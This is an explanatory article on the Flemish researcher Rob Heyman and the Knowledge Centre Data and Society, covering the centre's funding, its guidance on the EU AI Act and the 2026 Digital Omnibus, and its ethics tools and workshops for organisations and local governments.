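# Rob Heyman on AI policy and ethics in Flanders

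## Who is Rob Heyman, and what is the Knowledge Centre Data and Society?

Rob Heyman is a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels. He studies what organisations do with people's data and how those people can have a say in it. He is a senior researcher at imec-SMIT, the research group on media, innovation and technology that VUB shares with the research institute imec. He has also served as a coordinator of the Knowledge Centre Data and Society (Kenniscentrum Data en Maatschappij). The government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, funds the centre's work on the legal, ethical and social aspects of data and artificial intelligence.

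### Heyman's career

Heyman has master's degrees in communication sciences and philosophy. He completed his doctorate at VUB in 2016 with a thesis on the commodification of personal information on Facebook, or how what people share about themselves becomes something a company can sell. He writes in his biography for his research group, SMIT's *Prof. Dr. Rob Heyman*, that in 2017 he learned to be a stakeholder manager at Levuur, a Belgian consultancy that brings together the parties with an interest in a project. This was probably side training rather than a career change, since VUB lists him as a senior researcher at imec from 1 February 2016, with no end date.

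In the same biography, Heyman finds it odd that people know so little about data in an age of big data, and he describes how he tries to change that. He first traces what happens to data inside a service and explains it in short texts, scenarios and pictures that a layperson can follow. He then runs co-creation sessions, in which the people affected by a technology help to design it. In these sessions he compares what an organisation does today with what users, regulators or innovators expect of it. He also uses privacy impact assessments, which are structured checks of what a system could do to people's privacy, and surveys of how well people understand the subject. *Rob Heyman*, a profile at the Brussels AI institute FARI, describes the purpose of this work as bringing societal, legal and ethical values into a project while developers are still building it. Heyman has taught online marketing,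 research methods and privacy at VUB and its French-speaking counterpart, ULB.

Heyman is not a lawyer or a computer scientist by training, but the centre he coordinates spends much of its time explaining a law. This is partly why the centre needs partners.

The date Heyman became coordinator is harder to establish. FARI calls him "a coordinator" of the centre in an undated profile. *AI in Vlaanderen*, a policy paper he wrote with De Moor, De Vos and two others, describes all five authors as active in the Flemish AI programme and names the centre as part of it. The news events it mentions suggest that it dates from the second half of 2022. Heyman probably still held the role in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. His VUB profile does not mention the coordination, though it shows that he was still active at the university that year. It lists him as the lead on the sixth round of amai!, a programme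 that involves citizens in AI research, from March 2026 to February 2027, and as a co-applicant on a Brussels AI project that runs until April 2029. It also lists a 54-page report for the Flemish government on digital change in the cultural sector, which he wrote with F. Heymans and which is dated 31 March 2026.

### The Flemish AI plan and the founding of the centre

The centre goes back to March 2019, when Philippe Muyters, then the Flemish minister for work, economy, innovation and sport, presented an AI plan to the government. The Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019) had the economic aim of encouraging Flemish companies to digitalise further and, in particular, to use AI. Muyters placed Flanders in the middle internationally, behind the United States and China and, on many measures, behind Sweden, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands.

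Ethics was one part of this economic programme. Muyters granted that worries about AI were often justified, but complained that debates about them tended to get stuck on possible harms and miss the opportunities, for instance in health care. He wanted to have the discussion early, at the design stage. He cited Amazon's recruitment tool, which had produced discriminatory results that he thought an earlier debate could have prevented. For this purpose he proposed a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek" (ethics knowledge centre), which would follow international thinking on the ethical use of AI in industries from biotechnology to food and give expert advice whenever policy questions came up in Flanders.

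By the time the centre opened, it had a different name and a wider brief that included law and the social effects of AI. Under the plan, existing organisations were to carry out the whole programme, without a new institution. In line with this, VUB TechTransfer, the university's office for bringing research into use, presents the centre as a combination of three research groups that already existed: imec-SMIT at VUB, imec-MICT at Ghent University and the Centre for IT and IP Law at KU Leuven.

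The groups' fields suggest what each brings to the centre. The Leuven lawyers provide legal expertise in information technology and intellectual property. imec-MICT studies media, innovation and communication technologies, and adds a second group of researchers on how people take up and use new technology. The Brussels group, SMIT, has more than 150 researchers and studies subjects including digital inclusion, ethics and privacy, citizen engagement and media policy. SMIT counts the centre as one of its three outreach programmes, along with Mediawijs, which works on digital and media literacy, and Mediapunt, which gathers research on media. Because SMIT helps to run the centre, Heyman is both a researcher in the group and a coordinator of the centre.

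Hilde Crevits, by then Flemish minister of Innovation, opened the centre, which is on the VUB campus. Muyters was still the responsible minister in March, and OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025) gives 2019 as the starting year, so the opening most likely took place in the later part of that year. According to Computable, a Belgian news site for the IT trade, Crevits said at the opening that science and technology drive social progress but also call for deep ethical reflection. She expected ethical frameworks to widen public support for digitalisation and AI, and to set Flanders, Belgium and Europe apart from the world's great powers.

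Crevits was therefore asking for two things that can conflict. A centre that warns companies frankly about a harmful system may slow the uptake that the plan was meant to speed up. VUB TechTransfer describes the mission as helping Flanders achieve the "greatest social and/or economic benefits of AI", without ranking one kind of benefit above the other.

### The money

The Flemish government has put 32 million euros a year into the plan, according to *The Flemish AI Plan*, a page by EWI, the government's department for economy, science and innovation. Muyters's note mentions 30 million, but the amounts in its breakdown add up to 32 million, which is also the figure in OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025). EWI's *The three parts more in detail* lists 12 million for basic research, 15 million for helping companies use AI, and about 5 million for "flanking policy", the department's term for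 the measures that surround the other two.

Most of that last part, 3 million euros, pays for education and training, and about 1.1 million goes to informing the general public. The centre receives 750,000 euros a year, a little over two per cent of the plan. That can support only a small team. By comparison, EWI counts about 150 doctoral students, 100 senior researchers and 90 professors in the research programme.

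The centre's budget has not grown since 2019 either. In 2025 EWI merged into a larger department, WEWIS, whose plan for that year allocates 756,000 euros to the centre (Departement WEWIS, 2025). The plan groups it with twelve other specialised knowledge institutions, including the botanic garden in Meise and the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, and only one of the thirteen receives less. Belgian wages rise automatically with prices, so almost the same sum pays for less work than it did in 2019. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) found that the research programme, by contrast, received extra money to help cover its rising staff costs.

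Van der Graaf and colleagues, from the consultancy Technopolis, carried out that evaluation for the Flemish government at the end of the plan's first period, 2019 to 2023. They looked mainly at the research programme and less closely at the centre. The people they interviewed were positive about the centre, but the evaluators left open whether it had made citizens more aware of AI or professionals more knowledgeable, because they had not set out to measure either. They were more critical of how the government had organised the plan. They thought it inefficient that the centre had its own steering group, made up of largely the same parties as the steering group for the whole plan. They also saw little contact between the supporting measures and the part of the plan that serves companies. They advised the government to continue the plan, but with measurable goals for each part.

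The 2025 budget shows that funding continued after the first period, but it covers only one year, so it does not show how long the centre's current funding will last. The centre was still hiring in April 2026, when an ethicist joined it, according to SMIT's *Dennis Vanden Auweele*.

### What the centre does and who runs it

The centre's work falls between research and advice. EWI expects it to draw up recommendations for policymakers and guidelines for companies, for example on how to keep an AI system from systematically disadvantaging one group of people. EWI also expects a yearly survey of how far citizens accept and trust AI. *Sultan Erdogan*, a speaker's page from CPDP, the Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection, also lists practical tools, workshops, and the monitoring of new policy and legislation at Flemish, Belgian and European level. The centre sets its activities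 in an annual plan.

The centre's budget is too small for it to advise every company in Flanders individually, and the founders did not intend it to. They planned to work largely through umbrella organisations, such as business federations. The centre would give these organisations knowledge and guidelines and train their trainers, and the federations would pass the material on to their members. The centre also teaches directly. Its website has advertised a three-day course on the ethical and legal guidance of AI projects, alongside *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, a tool on the duty to make staff competent in the use of AI.

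The centre's work has no legal force, and the OECD classes it as a non-binding initiative. The centre can explain a rule and recommend a way to meet it, but it cannot inspect a company, approve an AI system or impose a fine. Even if a company follows the centre's advice, a regulator or court may interpret the rule differently.

Pieter Duysburgh, the operational lead, manages the centre day to day. He studied sociology and journalism and previously worked on sexual health, participatory design and digital inclusion. According to SMIT's *Pieter Duysburgh*, he also works on his own projects at the centre, on how organisations can build ethics into the governance of their AI projects and how employees can take part when AI is introduced at work. Heyman's title of coordinator comes without a comparable list of duties. The centre's publications are therefore not necessarily by Heyman or Duysburgh,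 and they count as evidence of Heyman's own opinion only where he signed them.

### The AI Act in outline

Much of the centre's advice concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they have uses it lists as risky for safety or rights, such as selecting job applicants. Companies may sell these only if the systems meet requirements that include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to a lighter duty of openness, so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and most remaining software faces few obligations. The large general-purpose models on which many chatbots run have separate rules. The duties also depend on a company's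 role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in their professional work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks CVs, the firm is the provider and the employer who ranks applicants with it is the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system has heavier duties than the deployer, who must, among other things, follow the instructions for use and put a competent person in charge of oversight. An employer who puts its own name on the program takes on the provider's duties.

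In 2026 the EU also changed several of the dates on which these duties begin, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. On 26 August the centre published a new timeline in its *brAInfood* series to show organisations when they had to meet each obligation.

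## How does the centre explain the EU AI Act and follow AI policy?

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before a large part of the AI Act was due to start applying. The centre published its timeline of the new dates a month later and its AI literacy tool three days after that. Most of their guidance to organisations agrees with the text of the law, although a few phrases could mislead a reader who doesn't also read the law.

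### The duty to support AI literacy

The tool is an information sheet that covers four questions: what the AI literacy duty means, how to meet it, who checks compliance and what the penalties are. The duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems whatever the system's risk level, so even an accountancy office where staff draft letters with a chatbot has to comply. It covers an organisation's own staff and anyone else who works with AI on its behalf. *AI Literacy* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, gives freelancers as an example.

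The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, they now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what their staff already know, the setting in which they will use the system and the people on whom they will use it. Under the new article, no organisation has to guarantee a specific level of AI literacy for any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

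In the tool, the centre prints the old and new versions of Article 4 one after the other and describes the new duty as an *inspanningsverbintenis*, a legal term for an obligation to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. On that reading, a company that trains its recruiters sensibly has met its duty even if one of them still misreads the software's scores.

The old duty was less strict than the centre suggests, though. *Tijdlijn AI Act*, the page that accompanies the centre's timeline, contrasts the new rule with a duty to guarantee that staff were sufficiently literate. The old article required sufficient literacy only as far as possible.

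The centre also tells organisations that they need not systematically assess what their staff know about AI. This is an interpretation, since Article 4 does not mention testing, but it is a sound one because there is no required level of knowledge to test against. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly explains in *AI literacy* that the Act lays down no standard training. An employer still needs a rough idea of what its staff know, since it has to take that into account.

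The Act does not set a number of training hours or require a certificate. Judging by the wording of Article 4, an organisation must at least take some measure and fit it to its staff and the systems they use. Showing everyone the same general video might not be enough if some of them screen job applicants and others only translate e-mails. The centre gives similar advice. In October 2026 it ran a session on AI literacy with VAIA, the Flemish AI academy, at the Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen. According to the centre's *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, the speakers explained that a uniform approach rarely works, because different jobs and AI applications require different knowledge. They also discussed which employees have a key role in spreading AI skills through a company.

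More detailed expectations may follow. The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, has to adopt recommendations with common objectives. The recommendations are meant to guide the Commission and the member states in supporting organisations, so they will not set a fixed standard for each employee.

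The centre writes that the emphasis is now on support from the Commission and the member states rather than on sanctions. This is a fair description of the legislators' intention, but it doesn't mean that an organisation can safely ignore Article 4. The Digital Omnibus still requires each member state to have penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, and these may include warnings and other measures besides fines. The risk to a Belgian organisation therefore depends on Belgian rules as well as the EU text.

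The centre also reminds deployers of high-risk systems that they have a separate and stricter duty under Article 26 to assign human oversight to competent people. It writes that this duty continues to apply in full, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the whole part of the Act that contains Article 26. The content of the duty is unchanged, but for recruitment systems it begins only in December 2027.

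### Which duties apply and which have moved

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready and national authorities were behind schedule. The legislators expected that keeping the original dates would raise costs sharply. They gave high-risk uses such as recruitment another 16 months and AI in regulated products another 12. The centre's dates for these rules match the official text.

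| Duty | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a lighter duty since 27 July 2026 |
| First group of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency, such as making clear that a chatbot is a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
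| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By early December 2026, only the two sets of high-risk rules had yet to take effect. The new ban had made the Act stricter in one respect. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it by using a system to make such images.

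The centre has a separate guide to the Act's transparency duties, *AI Act transparantievereisten*, by Sabra Ibnouthen and Sultan Erdogan. An organisation using the guide first checks whether the Act covers its system, then works out which duties it has as a provider or deployer, and finally checks whether the information it gives people meets the general conditions. For each duty, it asks whether the duty applies, whether there is an exception and what it has to do in practice. Ibnouthen and Erdogan advise assessing each duty separately, since one system can trigger several and an organisation can be both a provider and a deployer.

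The guide's introduction mentions a transition period until 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market. In the regulation, this period applies only to providers' duty to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text as artificial. The provider of an older customer-service chatbot, for example, had no extra time to make sure that customers knew they were talking to a machine.

The timeline page also covers changes unrelated to dates, including one for machinery. The centre explains that AI in machines now has to meet only that sector's safety rules, instead of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. However, the European Union has ordered the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

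### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

An imaginary Flemish company with 60 employees buys a program to rank job applicants and uses it unaltered, under the supplier's name. The supplier is then the provider and the company is the deployer. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act makes an exception for minor and preparatory tasks on that list, but never for a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal characteristics almost always involves profiling. The company should therefore assume that the system is high-risk.

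The company already has to follow two sets of rules. It must support the AI literacy of the recruiters who work with the rankings, for instance by showing them how the program arrives at a score and when to distrust it. It must also avoid the banned practices, which include inferring people's emotions in the workplace. A program that scored candidates on their facial expressions in a video interview would therefore probably be illegal now, regardless of the high-risk deadlines.

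Most of its other duties come from Article 26 and start on 2 December 2027. From then on the company must follow the supplier's instructions for use and put a competent person in charge of oversight. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If its own employees can apply for vacancies through the system, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. For a company of this size, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower.

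These duties may not apply to this company in 2027. Under the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model, so the company could buy its copy in 2028 and remain outside the rules if the supplier had lawfully sold the same design before the deadline. For a public employer, the exemption would be temporary, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

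This exemption makes the supplier's updates legally important. Recruitment software changes often, and retraining a ranking model may or may not count as a significant change in design. The company needs information from the supplier and, in a doubtful case, a lawyer to settle that question, because a timeline cannot answer it.

It is just as hard to say when a rejected applicant's rights start to apply. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone that article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether an applicant can use the right before then. Data protection law may help sooner. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the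 Real World* (2026), a paper on how to explain AI decisions, cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the right to some form of explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That right concerns automated decisions. If a recruiter seriously reviews every application, the company can argue that it made no automated decision, but the argument is weaker if the recruiter simply invites the top five.

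The company may also want to check whether the program treats some groups unfairly. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers, too, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, as the centre notes on its timeline page. The company may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient for the check, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass them to anyone else, which seems to rule out sending them to the supplier for analysis. The new provision does not oblige the company to carry out such a check.

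The centre's guidance covers much of what the company needs. The company can use *De EU AI Act in 6 stappen*, another of the centre's tools, to work out which rules apply, and the timeline to find the dates. The centre presents the six steps as a first analysis. At the Flanders AI Forum, it also offered a session for companies that did not know where to begin, which included a checklist of first steps and covered what to agree with suppliers. For this company, a useful agreement would require the supplier to announce design changes and provide proper instructions for use.

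The company would need legal advice sooner if it had no recruitment program and its recruiters instead pasted CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for a ranking. The chatbot's maker may never have intended it for recruitment, and under Article 25 an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider. The company could then face a provider's heavier duties even though it wrote no software.

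Heyman did not sign the transparency guide or the account of the forum. Pieter Duysburgh wrote the account, which is dated 2 December 2026 and gives his title as "Coördinator". It is therefore less certain that Heyman still held that role by then, although the two may have shared it.

### Trying out rules and following new ones

The centre also uses policy prototyping, which means testing draft rules or guidelines with the people who would have to apply them. SMIT's *Frederic Heymans* lists this as part of the work of Heymans, a researcher at the centre whose name is easily confused with Rob Heyman's. Heymans trained in journalism and communication studies, and his doctoral research examines how organisations put policy frameworks for digital technology into practice and what role stakeholders play. SMIT does not list the provisions the centre has tested, the number of participants or the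 resulting recommendations, so the effect of this work on the AI Act is unknown.

The method could help clarify the Act's rules on instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must describe, where applicable, the technical features relevant to explaining its output. For the program that ranks applicants, one provider might list the factors behind a score, while another might add how much each factor counts or how often the program is wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards* proposes a standard card for this information. In a prototyping exercise, several providers could each write instructions for their own product, and employers could then try to use them. If the texts differed widely or the employers could not use them, the organisers would know which words in the rule needed clarifying.

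Companies that volunteer for such an exercise are probably more conscientious than average, and a workshop can show that a rule is unclear but not whether companies will obey it once they understand it. The exercise is also most useful while a text can still change, which is no longer true of the AI Act but is true of much of the guidance on it. The European Union now expects the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits with existing product rules, and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 for monitoring high-risk systems after they are sold. The Commission must pay particular attention to small companies and local authorities when it writes its guidelines, and a Flemish centre that works with both could test drafts with them.

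The centre runs an AI & Data Policy Monitor to follow such developments, and Heymans also contributes to it. Belgium's division of powers means the centre has to follow Flemish and federal policy as well as European law. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the federal economy ministry was coordinating the introduction of the AI Act, while Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels each had its own AI strategy. The federal government also set up an independent advisory committee on data and AI ethics in May 2024, and Belgium has an AI observatory that brings together data on AI applications, start-ups, research and training.

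The Digital Omnibus shows more clearly how quickly the centre turns such news into advice. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, and the centre had its explanation of the new dates online 33 days later, at the end of the summer holidays. By then the transparency duties had applied for more than three weeks, but organisations still had over three months before the new ban and the marking deadline of 2 December.

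## How does the centre help organisations put ethical principles into practice?

The AI Act settles only some of the questions an organisation faces when it introduces AI. A town can meet every legal duty for a chatbot without knowing whether residents need one or which official should answer for its mistakes. The centre offers card sets, workshops and courses for questions like these, all of them voluntary. Heyman has made similar tools with colleagues at imec-SMIT.

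### Card sets for future users and for teams

Heyman made the Human-AI Collaboration Cards (September 2024) with Pop Stefanija, van Belle and Laenens for PEER, a European research project on AI assistants, so the cards are not a product of the centre. Researchers use them early in a project, in workshops with the people who will later work with the system.

imec-SMIT's *Human-AI Collaboration Cards* (2024) describes a workshop for defining requirements for how people and AI will work together. There may be no working system to try yet, and most people find it hard to say what they want from something they cannot see, so the workshop uses cards that stand for parts of the planned system. Participants combine the cards into the kind of collaboration they would prefer. Users of a planning assistant, for instance, might want it to propose a schedule and give its reasons but leave the approval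 to a person. Developers can then check their design against these requirements.

Because participants work with systems the project team already has in mind, they can influence how an assistant behaves but are less likely to conclude that nobody needs it. imec-SMIT lists the cards' development status as "concept", so they are closer to a prototype than to a finished product.

The centre's own card set, GenAI Blind Spots, is for organisations whose staff use generative AI or soon will. Each card has a central question, a short explanation, an example and discussion questions. The cards cover four areas: how developers build AI applications, how organisations use them, what the output can lead to, and the wider effects on the organisation and society. One card is about shadow use, which is employees using AI tools without their employer's knowledge or against its policy. A team that discusses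 this card may find out that several colleagues do this every day. The team should come away having noticed a risk and thought about a response, but it does not get a score or an approval.

VUB says the centre made the set using workshops with experts, advice from professionals involved in AI training, and research on the ethics of generative AI. The cards are free to download in Dutch and English, and a printed set costs 10 euros.

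The idea of blind-spot cards is older. Ania Calderon, Dan Taber, Hong Qu and Jeff Wen developed a set called AI Blindspot during a programme at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. MIT Media Lab's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities* presents the set's eleven themed cards, which follow a project from planning and building to deployment and monitoring. The card on discrimination by proxy, for example, deals with models that don't use a protected characteristic but still disadvantage a group by using something closely related to it, such as a postcode, which can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin.

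The centre probably based its cards on these, which have a similar name and a licence that allows anyone to adapt them. This is unconfirmed, however, and VUB does not list the earlier set among the sources of GenAI Blind Spots. Calderon and her colleagues wrote mainly for teams that build a model, while much of the centre's set concerns staff who use a model that someone else built.

### An illustration: a town considers a chatbot

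The centre also has a workshop for finding uses of AI, called "Wat is jouw idee voor AI?" (What is your idea for AI?). It ran a version for local authorities in January 2024, with the message that everyone can help to think about the use of AI. In four steps, participants think up ideas, explore them, assess them and work out the best one.

For example, a town of 20,000 people could hold such a session with its front-desk staff, a social worker, the web editor and the IT manager. They might propose two chatbots for residents, one that tells people when to put out their bins and one that advises them on allowances.

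They discuss how difficult each idea would be to carry out and how new it would be for the town, then place it on a grid with fields marked NOW, HOW? and WOW!. In the usual version of this grid, NOW is for easy and familiar ideas, HOW? for new but difficult ones, and WOW! for new and feasible ones. The bin chatbot might go under WOW!. The allowance chatbot probably belongs under HOW?, because the rules depend on each household and a wrong answer could cost a family money.

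Each table then chooses its best idea and has 25 minutes to turn it into a concept on a template. To consider the ethics, the centre recommends in its slides the Tarot Cards of Tech, an existing deck of questions about a product's unintended effects.

Neither question on the grid concerns harm or usefulness to residents, and participants get the ethics cards only after their table has picked a favourite idea. By then they have a reason to defend that idea and little time to examine it.

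The town could make up for this by first writing down what the chatbot is for. Under the AI principles of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency, an organisation must document the purpose of each application and consider whether AI is suitable for it and whether a less intrusive solution exists. If residents call the town hall mostly because they cannot find the waste calendar, a clearer web page may be enough.

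If the town still wants the chatbot, its staff could continue with GenAI Blind Spots, a tool for finding what people have overlooked. The centre presented it to companies at the Flanders AI Forum alongside the tool for finding ideas. The staff might discuss what happens if the chatbot gives last year's collection dates, and who would notice. An older checklist from the centre adds questions about who can access users' data and what the organisation will do if someone attacks the system. *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur*, a guide from VVSG, the association of Flemish towns and municipalities, warns that AI systems learn from data that may contain unintended prejudices. The staff could test whether the chatbot gives worse answers to residents who write imperfect Dutch.

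Some residents will not use the chatbot at all. In their presentation *AI en digitale inclusie*, Duysburgh and Vanneste (2024) asked whether people who already struggle with digital technology are further disadvantaged if they cannot work with generative AI. They considered AI's effect on digital inclusion still undecided. Until this is clearer, the town would do well to keep its telephone line and front desk open.

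By the end of the workshop, the staff might have agreed on a chatbot that answers only questions about waste, links to the official calendar, tells users it is a machine (as the AI Act requires), and passes difficult questions to a colleague. They might also want an official to read a sample of its conversations each month. The town's management, not the workshop, has to assign that job and decide what happens if the official finds serious errors.

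### AI governance in the Flemish administration

The Flemish administration faces the same problem on a larger scale. Under its existing principles, AI systems should be democratic, trustworthy and human-centred, and the staff who use them should be competent, handle data carefully and consider people and the planet. To be trustworthy, a system must meet eight conditions, including transparency, human oversight and a way to contest results.

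In 2026 the centre published the findings of a project on how to apply these principles. It worked on the project with UNESCO's Ethics of AI team and Digitaal Vlaanderen's AI expertise centre. The three partners talked to experts and held three workshops to develop a shared vision of responsible AI use within the administration. The European Union paid for the work through its Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states carry out reforms.

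The project belongs to a wider programme, which the OECD's *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025) describes as an effort to improve the administration's capacity to govern AI. The programme includes UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a government is for AI. It also helps the administration apply new digital laws quickly, especially the AI Act.

The partners thought the principles were good but saw that they lacked a structure to carry them out. The centre's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("give your AI principles a backbone") lists three open questions: which rules staff must follow, how the administration will check that they do, and how it will put things right if they do not. The centre concludes that principles need guidelines, procedures, assigned responsibilities, staff awareness and a way to monitor the results. It holds public bodies to a higher standard than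 companies because their decisions have a large impact, they should set an example, and strict European rules apply to them.

The first of six recommendations is to give the principles this backbone. The second is for each organisation to build its own arrangements on a shared foundation. The others are to give governance the appropriate weight at the right moment, maintain it permanently, accept more responsibility as the use of AI grows, and keep humanity in the loop.

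The recommendation about weight matters for a small town. A chatbot that gives out collection dates hardly needs the scrutiny of a system that decides who gets a job interview. If every tool had to go through the same long procedure, staff would have a reason to avoid the procedure. A shared foundation would also help, since a town of 20,000 people is unlikely to have an AI ethicist. The administration would still have to make the hardest decision, which is who may stop a system that a department wants to keep.

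### The culture sector and the 2026 courses

Heyman worked on a similar question for museums, theatres and other cultural organisations. His March 2026 report with Frederic Heymans sets out a values framework for the sector's digital change and a strategy for implementing it. The title VUB lists covers both problems in the UNESCO project, which are agreeing on values and getting organisations to act on them. The report is credited jointly to the two researchers rather than to the centre.

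The centre also offers a three-day course for professionals who are responsible for how their own organisation, or a client's, uses AI. The course is taught in Dutch and scheduled for November 2026. Participants follow one fictional project from beginning to end and practise with legal and ethical tools at each stage. Heyman was still contributing to the centre's work in May, when he wrote its announcement of the course, although Duysburgh was signing as coordinator by June.

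The centre is involved in a second course, taught in English at PUC, which provides continuing education at KU Leuven. It combines self-paced online study with four shorter meetings. In *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar*, the centre recommends its own course for people who want to work through a project, and the Leuven course for those who want a broader view of responsible AI across an organisation.

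### Who influences the rules, and who gets a say?

Workshops and shared visions depend on who takes part and what they hope to gain. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) explores how researchers can find out why companies, governments and others try to influence ethical guidelines and laws on AI. Heymans and Heyman both devised the study and wrote the text, and Heymans carried out the search and the analysis.

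They searched four academic databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar, for terms such as "stakeholder interests" and "hidden agendas", and also used three AI search tools. They accepted journal articles and relevant reports that were in English and available in full online. They read the abstracts first, then examined the promising studies more closely and kept 27.

The result is a survey of research methods, so it does not rank the motives of people in AI governance. Heymans and Heyman distinguish the interests and strategies that people declare from the intentions they hide. They also take several possible motives from earlier literature. Companies may favour voluntary rules because nobody can enforce them, or may try to delay legislation. Politicians may support what the political scientist Allan McConnell calls a placebo policy, which makes them look active but does not address the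 cause of a problem.

McConnell also has a framework for investigating a suspected hidden agenda. The researcher asks who is hiding what, from whom and how, and then looks at the consequences if it stays hidden or comes out. Heymans and Heyman see even more promise in ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among the people who make a policy and watches how they work. Interviews and documents mostly contain what people are willing to reveal. But they found only one study, of an information system in mental health care, that had used ethnography to uncover hidden agendas.

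Many of the other studies are also about subjects other than AI, such as smoking policy in South Korea and asylum policy in Australia. Heymans and Heyman acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether the methods suit innovation policy. Their search terms also favoured studies whose researchers already suspected concealment. The review therefore cannot show how common hidden motives are in AI governance, or that any particular company or official had them.

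Heymans and Heyman write that large technology companies are well placed to influence policy, while citizens and marginalised groups have very little say even though AI may harm them. Policymakers encourage small companies, but these companies often lack the money and expertise to benefit.

Heyman's work on citizen participation addresses part of this imbalance. The full title of the amai! round he leads describes citizen participation as a way to strengthen Flemish AI innovation. In June 2025 he and Pop Stefanija gave a talk about citizen juries as a tool for making and negotiating technology. In a citizen jury, a small group of residents hears evidence on a question, discusses it and gives a joint judgement. The imaginary town could ask such a jury about its allowance chatbot before asking suppliers for a price.

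A jury gives residents a voice, but the organiser usually chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. If the town asks only what tone the chatbot should take, the jury cannot easily reject the chatbot. Jurors may also arrive with exaggerated ideas about the technology. Pop Stefanija and Heyman gave another, related talk in January 2024 on how AI hype affects people's understanding of AI. Jurors would first need a plain explanation of the system, which is also the first step in Heyman's own co-creation method.

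### Can voluntary tools stand in for accountability?

Some critics warn against ethical work that has no consequences. In *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI"), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2025) argues that researchers who profit from the excitement about AI without saying what is going wrong are not really driven by values. She calls this a form of whitewashing and mentions "ethics washing" and "responsibility washing" as varieties. In her view, people who take values seriously must also dare to make different choices.

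Van Rooij was writing about the Netherlands and did not mention the centre. Her criticism is still relevant to the centre's tools, because a workshop that opens by asking for ideas for AI already assumes that the organisation should use it. An organisation could hold the session, publicise it and carry on as planned, which would not help a resident who later received wrong advice from its chatbot.

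People who make or study such tools share part of this concern. Calderon and her colleagues write on their oversight card that ethical principles are "futile unless monitored and enforced". Heymans and Heyman warn of ethics washing, which they describe as paying lip service to principles. They also criticise AI guidelines for relying too much on self-regulation.

The best defence of ethics tools is that they do a different job from enforcement. TNO (2024), the Dutch organisation for applied research, considers them valuable during development because they draw attention to goals, competing public values, responsibilities and effects on society. A regulator checks whether a system complies with the law, often after people have started using it, and may never check a chatbot that answers questions about waste collection. A workshop can take place while the design can still change, and the front-desk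 clerk who knows why residents call can speak up.

Guidance ethics, a Dutch approach, rests on a similar argument. Heyman contributed to a 2025 talk about it by his colleague Houben. Its practitioners want to accompany a technology as it enters society rather than judge it. Begeleidingsethiek, the platform behind the approach, describes sessions in which a moderator and the people involved examine one application in its practical setting, identify its risks and opportunities, and turn the results into proposals for its design.

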